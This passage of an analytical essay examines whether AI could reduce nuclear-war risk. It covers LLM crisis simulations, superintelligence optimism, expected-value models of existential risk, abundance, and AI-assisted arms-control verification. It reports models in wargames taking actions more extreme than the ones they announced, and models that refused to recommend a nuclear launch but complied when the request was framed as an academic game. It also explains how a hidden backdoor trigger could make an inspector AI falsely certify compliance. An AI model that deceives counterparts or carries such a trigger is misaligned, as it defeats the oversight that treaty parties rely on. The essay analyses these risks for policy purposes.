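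In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), Elbaum and Panter repeated part of this experiment with one small model. When they told it to write down thoughts about de-escalation before acting, its average escalation score fell by 57 percent, and the number of nuclear actions in ten simulations fell from about six to zero. They concluded that calls to keep such models out of national security work are premature.

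Their result is good evidence that a model's aggression isn't fixed. But the game did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a model that gave everything away would have scored well. And if fewer than 50 extra words can make a model much more peaceful, a government that wants a more warlike adviser could probably get one just as easily.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) pitted newer models against each other as leaders of two nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move and announced its own intended move. It then chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, which did not have to match its announcement.

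In 95 percent of the games, at least one side reached the level that Payne counts as tactical nuclear use. That level also includes threats against cities, so the figure may overstate how often anyone fired a nuclear weapon. All-out nuclear war happened three times, but a model deliberately chose it only once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a slightly less extreme action, and the game's random accidents escalated it to all-out war.

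No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even a symbolic one. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of nuclear threats and strikes.

Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics on every finding. GPT-5.2 reached the tactical nuclear level in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne can't fully separate the two effects.

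### What the rules reward

The rules of Payne's game explain at least part of this behaviour. On each turn, the side that escalates further generally gains territory, and a big enough lead wins the game. Nuclear strikes wear down both armies but do not reduce the value of winning. Fearon's bargaining range depends on losses that make fighting worth less to both sides. Without them, when one side's gain is always the other's loss, no settlement leaves both better off than fighting.

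Some of the instructions also ruled out a deal. In a contest over minerals, Payne told the models that "there is no partial victory, winner takes all", so they could not divide the prize. In another scenario, he told them that failing to strike first meant certain destruction. A model that made concessions under those instructions would have misunderstood them. The absence of concessions is therefore weak evidence that the same models would reject a reasonable compromise.

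In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, tried a game with fewer instructions. They gave AI players a border dispute between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, and let them set their own goals. The players found ways to avoid war, even after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson then told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players began using nuclear weapons.

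They ran each version only a few times and let the players write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, so they can't say which difference from Payne's game mattered. Other games point in the same direction, though. In the strategy game *Age of LLM* (2026), models won 28 of 36 matches by nuclear means and made peace once. All 18 matches played before the designers made conventional conquest easier ended in a nuclear victory. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which simulated a dispute over Greenland, all eight models escalated more when the prompt emphasised coercion, while an appeal to norms strongly reduced escalation.

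Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, instead blame the models' training data. Strategists have written a great deal about threats and resolve but much less about how to accept defeat, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. This explanation could be true even if League and Dawson are right about goals, since a model told to win would then draw its methods from those texts.

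The escalation matters even if telling a model to win helped cause it, because real governments often want to resolve a dispute on their own terms, as Ethiopia did at Badme. If models are restrained until someone gives them a goal like that, they will be restrained mainly when they advise leaders who are already willing to compromise.

### Asking for advice

An adviser recommends an action and leaves the decision to someone else. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested this role more directly by asking eight models to recommend an action in 151 scenarios written by international relations experts. It asked each question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time. Depending on the model, 8 to 23 percent of answers recommended either nuclear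 use or a nuclear threat.

Both this study and Payne's used GPT-5.2, so the choice of models can't explain the whole difference between 2 percent and 95 percent. Part of the difference arises because the first figure is a share of decisions and the second is a share of games. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or about 31 decisions by the two sides. If each decision had an independent 2 percent chance of being a nuclear strike, 46 percent of games would include at least one. The rest of the difference probably comes from the rules and from how each side responded to the other.

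The advice was also inconsistent. All five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the crisis questions, and for 24 percent a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. A president who asked the same question again might get different advice even though the facts had not changed.

The most encouraging result came from a small follow-up in which Jensen and colleagues let the models reject the listed options. On arms control, where the original choice was whether to cooperate, the models rejected the options in 14 of 24 answers and each time proposed cooperating on certain conditions. This suggests that the models can look for a compromise when the format allows it, though proposing conditions is much easier than getting a rival to accept them.

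Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared language models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers changed with the details of the scenario. Wording also affects whether a model will answer. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models refused when researchers asked directly about launching nuclear weapons, but complied when the same choice was a move in an academic game.

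### Could AI advice prevent a misunderstanding?

In theory, AI advisers could make war by mistake less likely. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note that advanced AI might be less prone than people to emotion and reasoning errors. On the B-59, a calm adviser could have listed other explanations for the depth charges, as Arkhipov and Maslennikov may have done.

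AI could also let officials practise against a simulated opponent. In NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), a wargame report from George Mason University, NATO defence attachés faced an AI that played Russia. The attachés and outside experts on Russia then judged whether its behaviour was plausible. Such practice might correct one officer's misconceptions, but it can't correct a mistake that the experts share, because an AI that reflected the mistake would seem plausible to them.

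Payne's games offer some evidence about private information, and it isn't very encouraging. Depending on the model, between 51 and 66 percent of predictions came within 50 points of the rival's actual move, on a scale of up to 1,000. Some of the largest errors came at critical moments. Twice, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of restraint just before GPT-5.2 destroyed it. The models also misled each other, so giving both sides a capable analyst did not remove the incentive to bluff. When Claude chose one of the more extreme actions, it went beyond what it had announced 60 percent of the time.

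AI may even leave rivals knowing less about each other. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI capabilities are harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could each believe their AI would win them a war. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* finds that not knowing how a rival's algorithms work makes escalation more likely, but only once the two sides are fighting below the nuclear level.

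AI could give leaders either more or less time to decide in a crisis. If it reduced the time needed to analyse a missile warning from ten minutes to one, a president would have nine more minutes to think. But Rendall and colleagues worry that military AI will speed up the fighting and leave leaders with less time. Most nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, but a leader with very little time may simply accept the machine's recommendation.

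An AI adviser may also tell leaders what they want to hear. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it made the model agree with users too readily. Jensen and colleagues found a less obvious way this can happen. When they added sentences to their prompts saying that the country's survival was at stake and that a nuclear strike was possible, three of the eight models recommended nuclear options 4 to 8 percentage points more often. A frightened official could write such a prompt without meaning to influence the answer.

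Human advisers flatter leaders too, but they don't all make the same mistakes. As League and Dawson observe, every copy of a model has the same biases, so asking it a thousand times won't reveal them. A president who consulted ten copies of one model would get ten similar opinions, and perhaps none would dissent as Arkhipov did.

It is also unclear how much leaders would act on the advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity. They preferred advice from ChatGPT to advice from another person, but neither kind of advice changed how much they gave. People may be more open to influence in an unfamiliar crisis than when deciding on a donation. Rautenbach's *Play to prevent* describes a more direct test, in which human players go through the same simulated crisis with and without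 AI support. Comparing their decisions would show what the advice had changed.

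## The claim that superintelligence would end other existential threats

People who expect AI to end the danger of nuclear war usually mean *superintelligence*, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Such a system would be far more capable than the language models that have played presidents in simulated crises. They disagree about whether superintelligence would advise governments or replace them.

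### Who makes the claim

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) made an early, cautious version of the claim in *Existential Risks*, arguing that it would be good to get superintelligence early because it would help reduce other dangers. His detailed example was a technical threat. He feared tiny self-replicating machines that could eat the biosphere, and thought superintelligence would shorten the dangerous interval between their invention and the arrival of defences. He added that superintelligence could advise on policy. He wrote that he had "nothing to add" to the vast existing literature on nuclear war.

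*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) argues that an aligned superintelligence (one whose goals serve people) could "help coordinate efforts to avoid war", counter new bioweapons and predict the effects of decisions that concern the whole world. Governments would still have to coordinate with one another.

McAleese (2022) makes the strongest form of the claim in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, arguing that an aligned superintelligence would by definition end all further existential risk, since it would not be a danger itself and would be "powerful enough to eliminate all further risks". But defining superintelligence this way doesn't show that a machine that knows how to remove a danger would be in a position to do it.

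Some advocates doubt that diplomacy can keep the nuclear risk low for long, because trade and prosperity seemed to be making war between great powers less likely until the mid-2010s, and then relations worsened within a decade. They argue that AI could succeed where politics has failed. A superhuman government would have no nation of its own to favour, they say, and countries that followed its advice would do so well that others would copy them.

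This at least explains how a solution might spread. But a country that pulls far ahead gives its rivals the same reason to attack early that B had when A was growing stronger, so this route to a solution could itself lead to war.

The heads of AI companies have been more careful about war than about disease or climate. In his 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age*, Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that triumphs such as fixing the climate would eventually become commonplace, but warned that without enough computing infrastructure, AI would become a scarce resource that people fight wars over. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to transform medicine, but wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that he saw "no strong reason" to think it would favour peace in the same way, because AI can help both sides of a conflict.

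*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) gives some idea of how often people make this argument. It uses language models to extract chains of reasoning about AI from 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, released between 2018 and March 2026. Six chains, from five speakers, held that superintelligent AI would solve humanity's existential threats. Only two other optimistic arguments about existential risk appeared in more chains. The most common pessimistic argument, that a misaligned superintelligence would eliminate humanity, appeared in 14. The optimistic argument is therefore not a fringe view among Fridman's guests, though they are not a representative sample.

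The study condenses the six chains into a few steps: humanity faces threats from nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and climate change; advanced AI can identify, neutralise or solve them; therefore AI is more likely to save humanity from self-destruction than to cause it. The steps do not include governments accepting the solution, and the conclusion does not follow without that. The speakers may have said more about this than the summary preserves.

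### Devising a solution and getting it adopted

For some threats, a good enough invention would almost certainly be adopted. If AI designed a vaccine against an engineered virus, a government could give it to its own citizens without anyone else's agreement. An incoming asteroid can't react to attempts to deflect it, and one country with a suitable rocket could protect everyone.

The most obvious remedies for nuclear war need a rival's consent. Ethiopia refused for more than ten years to accept border coordinates that were accurate to a metre. The nuclear test-ban treaty has a working network of monitoring stations but still lacks nine of the ratifications it needs to take effect. If a superintelligence had calculated the coordinates or designed the stations, the governments that refused would have had the same reasons to do so.

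Part of the nuclear danger is technical, though. Russia would not need a treaty to replace a warning system that mistakes sunlight for missiles, and AI might help it build a better one. Nobody knows how much of the risk comes from false alarms and how much from deliberate decisions. The two are hard to separate because a false alarm is most dangerous when relations are already bad.

One could object that a superintelligence would be good at politics too. It might notice a trade that no diplomat had thought of, or arrange concessions so that neither side has to go first on anything important. This could help a lot where both sides want an agreement but haven't found one.

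But rival governments would probably each have an AI advising them, and a well-advised government is hard to talk out of something it wants. If a single AI could persuade any leader of anything, leaders would no longer really be making the decisions, and peace would depend on who controlled the AI. McAleese's phrase "powerful enough" could mean either that governments agree to what the superintelligence proposes or that it (or its owner) can overrule them. These two routes to peace face different obstacles.

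### Problems that a computer can check

In the autumn of 2026, AI solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which dates from 1991 and concerns how sharply waves can focus. According to the company's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), the models found the proof on 18 October. A day later there was a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

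The same month, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the widely used assumption that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, grows exponentially with the problem's size. Human researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, followed in November and settled a question about prime numbers open since 1859.

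These results are evidence that superintelligence could invent a better vaccine or a cleaner way to make steel. They are weaker evidence that it could bring about peace, because a theorem has features that a peace settlement lacks. Mathematicians agree on exactly what a conjecture says before anyone proves it. The computer accepts a correct proof no matter who submits it, and a proved theorem stays proved even if some mathematicians would prefer it to be false.

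In the example where A and B dispute a prize worth 100, a few seconds of arithmetic is enough to find a peaceful split. Any split that gives A between 45 and 75 leaves both better off than war. An AI could prove this in Lean, but the proof would assume that A has a 60 percent chance of winning. If A's generals think the chance is 80 percent, they will reject that premise even if the proof is valid. The proof also gives no reason to choose a share of 60 for A over a share of 50, and it can't make A keep the agreement next year if A is stronger by then.

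A small dispute among mathematicians shows the difference. In November a committee of outside experts accepted OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. In its report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), the committee also said that the earlier human work behind the proof had not received proper credit.

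Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026) describes a wider dispute. Thousands of mathematicians have signed a declaration that reserves credit for humans, while Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author of its papers. The dispute involves no military force, but better proofs won't settle it because the two sides disagree about credit, not whether the proofs are correct.

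Mathematical proof can help with some parts of a peace agreement. An AI might prove, for example, that the software in a warhead scanner cannot leak the weapon's design. This would remove one excuse for refusing inspections, though a government could still refuse them for other reasons.

### How much a safer future is worth

The claim about superintelligence also affects how much effort surviving this century is worth. Many people who work on existential risk think reducing it is vastly more important than almost anything else, because so many people could live in the future. Thorstad (2022) examined this view in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, using a model that Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski had developed.

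If each century humanity survives is worth v, and every century brings the same risk r of extinction, the future is worth v × (1 − r)/r on average. That is only 4v at a risk of 20 percent, because humanity probably won't last long, but 999v at 0.1 percent.

Suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and has no effect on later centuries. The chance of survival rises by f × r. Surviving is worth v for this century plus v × (1 − r)/r for the later ones, which adds up to v/r. The gain is the product of the two, which is f × v because r cancels out.

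So halving this century's risk is worth 0.5v, whether the risk starts at 20 percent or at 2 percent. When the risk is high, halving it removes more, but the survivors face the same danger again in the next century. The gain stays modest even if life keeps improving. If the second century is worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on, halving a 20 percent risk gains 2.5v.

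Reducing this century's risk is worth far more if the danger is temporary. If the risk remains 20 percent this century but falls to 0.1 percent per century afterwards, surviving this century is worth v + 999v = 1,000v. Halving this century's risk raises the chance of survival by 10 percentage points, so it gains 100v, or 200 times as much as before.

The *time of perils* hypothesis is that risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity gets through this period. The name comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. The table applies Thorstad's formula to an act that halves this century's 20 percent risk.

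| Centuries of 20% risk, including this one | Gain if later risk is 1% per century | Gain if later risk is 0.1% per century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10v | 100v |
| 2 | 8.1v | 80v |
| 5 | 4.4v | 41v |
| 10 | 1.8v | 14v |
| 50 | 0.5v | 0.5v |

The argument requires the dangerous period to be short and the later risk to be tiny, so a political threat that AI fails to remove can greatly weaken it. If superintelligence ended every danger except war, and war still carried a 1 percent risk of extinction per century, halving today's risk would gain 10v instead of 100v.

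### Reasons to expect the danger to pass

People who think existential risk is high usually blame new technology. Later technology will probably be more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will rise. Anyone who expects risk to fall needs to explain why, and Thorstad finds the usual reasons weak.

Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would become wiser. Thorstad replies that neither explains how this would happen or why it would reduce risk so much. He considers the example of greater unity between nations. China and India each have more than 15 percent of the world's population, so a world government would have less than seven times as many people to protect as either has now. Even for a country with 5 percent, the increase would be only twentyfold. He concludes that unity could make reducing risk at most 20 times as important to a government, which is far less than the argument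 needs. This seems to underrate how much unity would reduce the risk of war, since a world government would have no rival state to fight. But forming one would take the kind of political change that the optimists are trying to explain.

Thorstad takes an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. Aschenbrenner argues that as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. Thorstad objects that the biggest dangers come from technology, not consumption, and that safety research can itself be dangerous. For example, a country that can deflect an asteroid away from the Earth could also deflect one towards it. Countries also have a reason to free-ride on one another's safety spending.

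Settling other planets would protect humanity against asteroids and supervolcanoes. But Ord estimates the existential risk from all natural causes at about 1 in 10,000 per century, compared with 1 in 6 from all causes this century.

Thorstad did not try to answer the argument that AI would end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage the risks. He said in a footnote that this argument raised too many questions for one paper. In a version for the Effective Altruism Forum that August, he concluded that the arguments that do not appeal to AI are too weak. If he is right, much of the case that surviving this century is enormously valuable depends on what superintelligence would do afterwards.

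In 2022, Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, listed some reasons to expect AI to help end other existential threats. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Time of perils* quotes his list. He argued that aligned AI would block threats from misaligned AI, and that AI police could enforce, for billions of years, treaties against war with weapons of mass destruction. He also argued that the world would keep changing until it reached some stable arrangement, and then stay there.

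This is a good explanation of why peace might last once AI police were in charge, but it doesn't explain why nuclear-armed rivals would accept them. The instability before a stable arrangement is reached could include a nuclear war. A stable arrangement could also be terrible, such as a dictatorship that nobody can overthrow.

Another reply is that a temporary peak in risk is no stranger than a permanent rise. Humanity has survived for some 300,000 years, so the risk of extinction must have been low for most of that time, and perhaps it will be low again. This is a fair answer to anyone who assumes by default that the danger is permanent. But the risk of nuclear war was zero before 1945 because nobody could build the bomb, and people won't forget how. Something else has to keep the risk low from now on, and humanity's long survival doesn't show what that would be.

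### What a delay would cost

If superintelligence would end other existential threats, each year without it prolongs humanity's exposure to them. McAleese weighed this against the benefit of another year of AI safety research. He guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of research would lower that chance by about one percentage point.

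Using Ord's estimates, he calculated that nuclear war, climate change, natural disasters and similar dangers add about 0.003 percentage points of existential risk a year. A year's delay would therefore remove about 300 times as much risk as it added. The guess about AI research could be wrong by a factor of ten without changing the conclusion. On these figures, even someone who is certain that superintelligence would end the threat of nuclear war has very little reason to hurry.

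Ord's estimate for nuclear war is only 1 in 1,000 per century because it counts only wars that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. A war that killed a billion people might not count. If we include any nuclear war and assume, for illustration, a 1 percent chance each year, the chance of at least one over ten more years is nearly 10 percent. An AI that could prevent such a war would then be worth having soon, but this is the task for which AI would depend most on governments' consent.

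McAleese thinks the dangers from other new technologies, such as engineered pandemics, are a better reason for speed. Ord's estimates of these risks total about 8 percent this century, or roughly 0.1 percentage points a year if spread evenly. This rate can illustrate how much risk each year of delay would add.

Suppose that existential risks other than AI total 0.1 percent a year, and that superintelligence would end them all as soon as it arrived. A ten-year delay would then add 1 − 0.999^10, or about one percentage point, to the probability of an existential catastrophe. But if half of the risk comes from conflicts that governments refuse to settle, that half would continue with or without superintelligence, and the delay would add only about half a point. If nine-tenths of the risk comes from such conflicts, the delay would add about a tenth of a point.

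The AI may also help with the political half. If governments had a 20 percent chance of adopting its solutions, the expected harm from delay would rise from 0.5 to 0.6 points.

The share of other existential risks that superintelligence could end would not affect the decision to delay it if ten years of safety research removed ten points of AI risk, as McAleese's guess implies. But suppose the research removed only 0.7 points. Waiting would then be a mistake if superintelligence could end all the other risks, but the right choice if it could end only half. Two people who agree about the dangers of AI and the pace of safety research could then still disagree about delay because they disagree about how much of the remaining risk is political.

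### Bostrom's case for speed

Bostrom's 2026 argument for moving quickly is mostly about ageing. He considers only the interests of people already alive, about 170,000 of whom die every day. He supposes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would raise this to about 1,400 by keeping their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone at once, their life expectancy still rises as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97 percent.

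This conclusion barely depends on ending war. Suppose superintelligence cured ageing but left a 0.1 percent chance every year of a war that kills everyone. Life expectancy after the launch would fall from 1,400 years to about 580, but the acceptable risk would fall only from 97 to 93 percent. The conclusion depends much more on how far medicine extends life. If superintelligence added just 20 years, the acceptable risk would be 33 percent.

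It also depends on whose interests count. Someone who gives weight to future generations would be much less willing to risk extinction to save people alive today. Bostrom leaves that perspective for later work.

Even if the highest acceptable risk is 97 percent, waiting may be better than launching at that level, because AI may become safer in the meantime. If the risk is 20 percent and research cuts it by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting removes two percentage points of risk, while about 2.5 percent of people die of other causes. These nearly balance, and under Bostrom's basic formula the best delay is about eight months. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system, so he advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the capability quickly and then pausing for perhaps a few months or years before using it fully.

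A pause at that point would require rivals to hold back just when the technology was most valuable. Bostrom acknowledges that nobody controls the timing, and that nearly superintelligent AI could raise the geopolitical stakes enough to start a major war. His list of ways a pause could go wrong includes an international agreement under which some countries secretly cheat or accusations of cheating lead to conflict. Governments would have to deal with this commitment problem before they had an aligned superintelligence to help them.

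## Abundance, monitoring and binding promises as AI's routes to peace

Advanced AI could make peace more attractive to rival governments without overruling them. It could make the world so rich that fighting for a larger share isn't worth the risk, check that both sides keep an agreement, or enforce one. Governments would have to consent to any of these, so success depends largely on what they must agree on beforehand.

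### A thousand times as much to share

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, made the case for abundance in a 2018 talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. The first word of the title combines "utopia" with the name of the economist Vilfredo Pareto. Economists call a change Pareto-preferred if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off.

When two countries divide a fixed stock of resources, each can gain only at the other's expense. Moderate growth does little to change this. If the total grows by half and one country takes 90 percent, the other ends up poorer than it began. But if AI multiplies the total by 1,000, even a country left with 10 percent is far richer than before.

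Drexler assumes, for illustration, that every doubling of wealth is worth the same amount. The table applies this to two countries that each start with half the wealth, and gives the number of times a country's wealth doubles. A negative number means the country gets poorer.

| Growth in the total | Country takes half | Country takes 90% | Country takes 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.8 | −2.3 |
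| 50% | 0.6 | 1.4 | −1.7 |
| 1,000-fold | 10.0 | 10.8 | 7.6 |

Seizing 90 percent instead of half adds the same 0.8 doublings in every row, but the country risks much more to get it when growth is large. If a failed attempt leaves the country where it started, then with 50 percent growth the attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 41 percent. With thousandfold growth, the chance has to be above 92 percent, and higher still if failure could mean nuclear war.

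Drexler's 2024 article, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, adds in a footnote that this scale probably overstates the temptation. Most people would care much more about going from $100,000 a year to $200,000 than from $100 million to $200 million. If the same is true of governments, the last 0.8 doublings matter less to them than the earlier ones.

The growth also has to come quickly, and leaders have to expect it. At the 3.5 percent a year that Drexler gives as typical for the world economy, a thousandfold increase takes about 200 years. Even at 30 percent it takes 26 years. A leader who looks five years ahead at 30 percent growth expects the total to grow only 3.7-fold, and should then try to seize 90 percent of it if the chance of success is above 69 percent. Drexler knew that governments did not take thousandfold growth seriously, so he proposed unofficial talks to prepare draft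 agreements that governments could adopt once AI made such growth believable.

The argument depends heavily on extra wealth mattering less as people get richer. In the earlier bargaining example, the value of the prize was proportional to its size, and A and B could not agree because their estimates of A's chances were 40 percentage points apart. If AI made that prize 1,000 times larger and the losses from war stayed the same, A and B would be even further from a deal. A deal would become possible again only if war would destroy more than 40 percent of the larger prize. A nuclear war probably would, but the quick seizure of a few mines or chip factories might not.

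### What growth cannot multiply

The philosopher Jens Jørund Tyssedal takes the opposite view in a 2026 article, *The Mirage of Abundance*, whose subtitle begins "Why AI Cannot End Scarcity". His University of Bergen staff profile, *Jens Jørund Tyssedal*, describes a wider project on goods whose supply is hard or impossible to increase, such as pristine nature, urban housing and high status.

The economist Fred Hirsch called these *positional goods* in 1976. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, argues that Hirsch meant scarce goods whose supply can barely increase, if at all, without a loss of quality, at least in the short or medium term. When more people want such a good, it either becomes crowded or goes to whoever ranks highest in something else, usually money or qualifications. The competition tends to be wasteful. If every applicant for a leadership job studies for two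 more years, the same number of them still get the job.

Countries' military rank works the same way. If two countries each build 1,000 times as many warships, they spend huge sums without changing their rank relative to each other.

Growth can even make goods in fixed supply more contentious. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) predicts that physical space on Earth will probably become more valuable as the economy grows, because nobody can make more of it. It also notes that people prize originals over perfect copies. AI could help Thailand build an exact replica of the temple at Preah Vihear, but that would not end the dispute over the real one. At Dayton, Silajdzic wanted Ustikolina for the site of a mosque that no longer existed.

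On Drexler's scale, greater wealth doesn't make it easier to compensate the loser of a dispute. He assumes that extra wealth matters less to countries as they get richer, which makes them less greedy for resources but also harder to buy off. If a government values a holy place as much as a doubling of its country's wealth, compensating it costs as much as the country already owns, whether the country is poor or rich. If extra wealth loses value faster than that, as his footnote suggests, there may be no payment large enough.

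Koçak and colleagues found one guest on Lex Fridman's podcast who argued that abundance would ease conflicts between value systems. This is plausible for conflicts over money, such as whether a country should fund religious schools or hospitals, but less so when two groups regard the same hill as sacred.

Security is a more serious problem than holy places because it affects every pair of rivals. A country that gets 10 percent of the thousandfold total becomes 200 times richer, but a rival with the other 90 percent can outspend it on weapons by nine to one. The poorer country may therefore reject such a deal.

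Drexler concedes that the value people place on power over others "remains problematic". He asserts that countries with very unequal resources can still be secure against each other, but leaves the proof for later work. In 2018 he hoped that purely defensive weapons would let countries leave an arms race. Missile defence gives little support to this hope, because it can also help the side that strikes first.

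The growth itself could upset the balance of power. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, two researchers on the long-term effects of AI, imagine two economies on the same accelerating path, one a step ahead. The leader is about 20 times as large as the follower after one step and about 150 times after two. A follower that foresees this may be tempted to attack early. MacAskill and Moorhouse also warn that a much larger industrial base could produce much larger nuclear arsenals. They still expect the prospect of abundance to encourage cooperation, and cite evidence that countries become less likely to fight as incomes rise.

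Abundance would therefore remove one cause of war, competition for things that factories and farms can make more of, and would make gambling on war less attractive. It would require the two sides to agree first on how to divide the gains and what the richer side may do with its share. Drexler predicted that great abundance would make fighting over resources in the South China Sea look absurd. He is probably right about the gas and fish. But cheap gas doesn't settle who controls the shipping lanes or who can base aircraft on the islands, which China and its neighbours also care about.

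### Sorting through the images

Rendall and colleagues suggest that AI could promote cooperation by helping to monitor arms control agreements. The simplest way is to use it to search more images than people can. In 2017, researchers at the University of Missouri used a neural network to look for surface-to-air missile sites across about 90,000 square kilometres of south-east China. Analysts who checked only the places it flagged finished in about 42 minutes on average, about 80 times faster than if they had searched every image.

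Speed is less useful if the AI raises too many false alarms. Suppose it checks 10,000 sites a month, one of which breaks a treaty, and catches 90 percent of violations. If it wrongly flags 1 percent of the innocent sites, it produces about 100 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. If it wrongly flags only 0.01 percent, it produces about one false alarm, and nearly half the alarms are real. Better AI could help most by reducing false alarms, because a government can reasonably ask to inspect a site if the alarm has an even chance of being real, but not if the chance is one in 100.

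Satellites can also reveal more if the country being observed cooperates. *Inspections Without Inspectors*, a Federation of American Scientists report by Igor Morić and Matt Korda, proposes that Russia and the United States help each other's satellites check what inspectors used to check under New START. A country might open a missile silo at an agreed time while a satellite passes over, and AI would help look for changes in the images. The 1991 START treaty set a precedent by letting each side ask the other to display its mobile missile launchers in the open.

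This is a sensible substitute for some of the lost inspections, because a government that fears spies may prefer a satellite overhead to foreigners at its base. But a satellite can't count the warheads under a missile's nose cone. The two countries would also have to agree on what to display and how often. Russia refused inspections in 2023 for reasons unrelated to how inspectors worked.

### An inspector that forgets

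AI could also work as an inspector that sees everything but reports almost nothing. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that engineers can make an AI system forget what it has learned, which nobody can do to a human inspector. A check might work like this:

1. Both governments agree on a rule, such as a ban on making new warheads at a certain plant, and on the AI that will check it.
2. The host country runs the AI on a sealed computer inside the plant, with access to its cameras and records.
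3. The AI reports only whether the plant has kept the rule.
4. The host destroys the computer's memory in front of the other side's officials.

Such an inspector could in theory also let a state prove its strength without exposing its secret weapons. Suppose A and B each let a trusted AI examine their arsenals and war plans, and the AI announces only that A has a 60 percent chance of winning. That figure replaces their estimates of 80 and 40 percent, and the bargaining range returns. Unlike a mediator that relies on what each side tells it, the AI would examine the weapons and documents itself. But both sides could still hide documents, and no document records exactly how much suffering a government would accept to win.

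As with sealed warhead scanners, neither side would fully trust a device that the other had built.

The host's fear that the inspector will leak secrets is the easier one to address. A device that can output only "yes" or "no" reveals at most one bit per report, whatever its software does. The host therefore only has to guard that output and prevent any other signal from escaping.

The AI inspector's verdict is much harder to trust. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser and her colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant a secret trigger that no feasible amount of outside testing will find. A host that trained the inspector could make it report "yes" whenever a certain pattern of lights appeared on camera.

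Random selection, which works for the warhead protocol, only partly helps here. The visitors could bring ten identical computers and let the host take nine apart. This would probably expose an extra transmitter in one of the computers, but not a trigger hidden in the model that runs on all ten.

Each government could instead train its own inspector and accept the result only when the two agree. That would catch many tricks, but if the inspectors disagreed, the governments would again argue about which one to believe. Both inspectors would also depend on the same cameras, so the host could deceive both with fake video. A workable version probably needs cameras and sensors that both sides have examined, which means letting foreign technicians into the plant at least once.

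AI itself may be the hardest thing to monitor, as Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe discuss in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. Nuclear weapons need distinctive plants that other countries can observe. But military and civilian AI are often identical, so checking a limit on one would mean looking into a country's military and business secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this a "dead zone" for arms control.

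They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for example by requiring watermarks or separate hardware. Companies might join to keep access to government contracts and rich markets. The scheme would help governments show their rivals that a system is civilian. It would do less against a government planning a surprise, which would have good reason to leave the watermark off.

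AI monitoring addresses half of the commitment problem by exposing a broken promise in time for the other side to respond. The parties must first agree on the rule, the inspector, the sensors and access to the site. Someone must also be willing to act when monitoring finds a violation. North Korea's nuclear tests showed that detection doesn't guarantee an effective response.

### Would a faster race be clearer?

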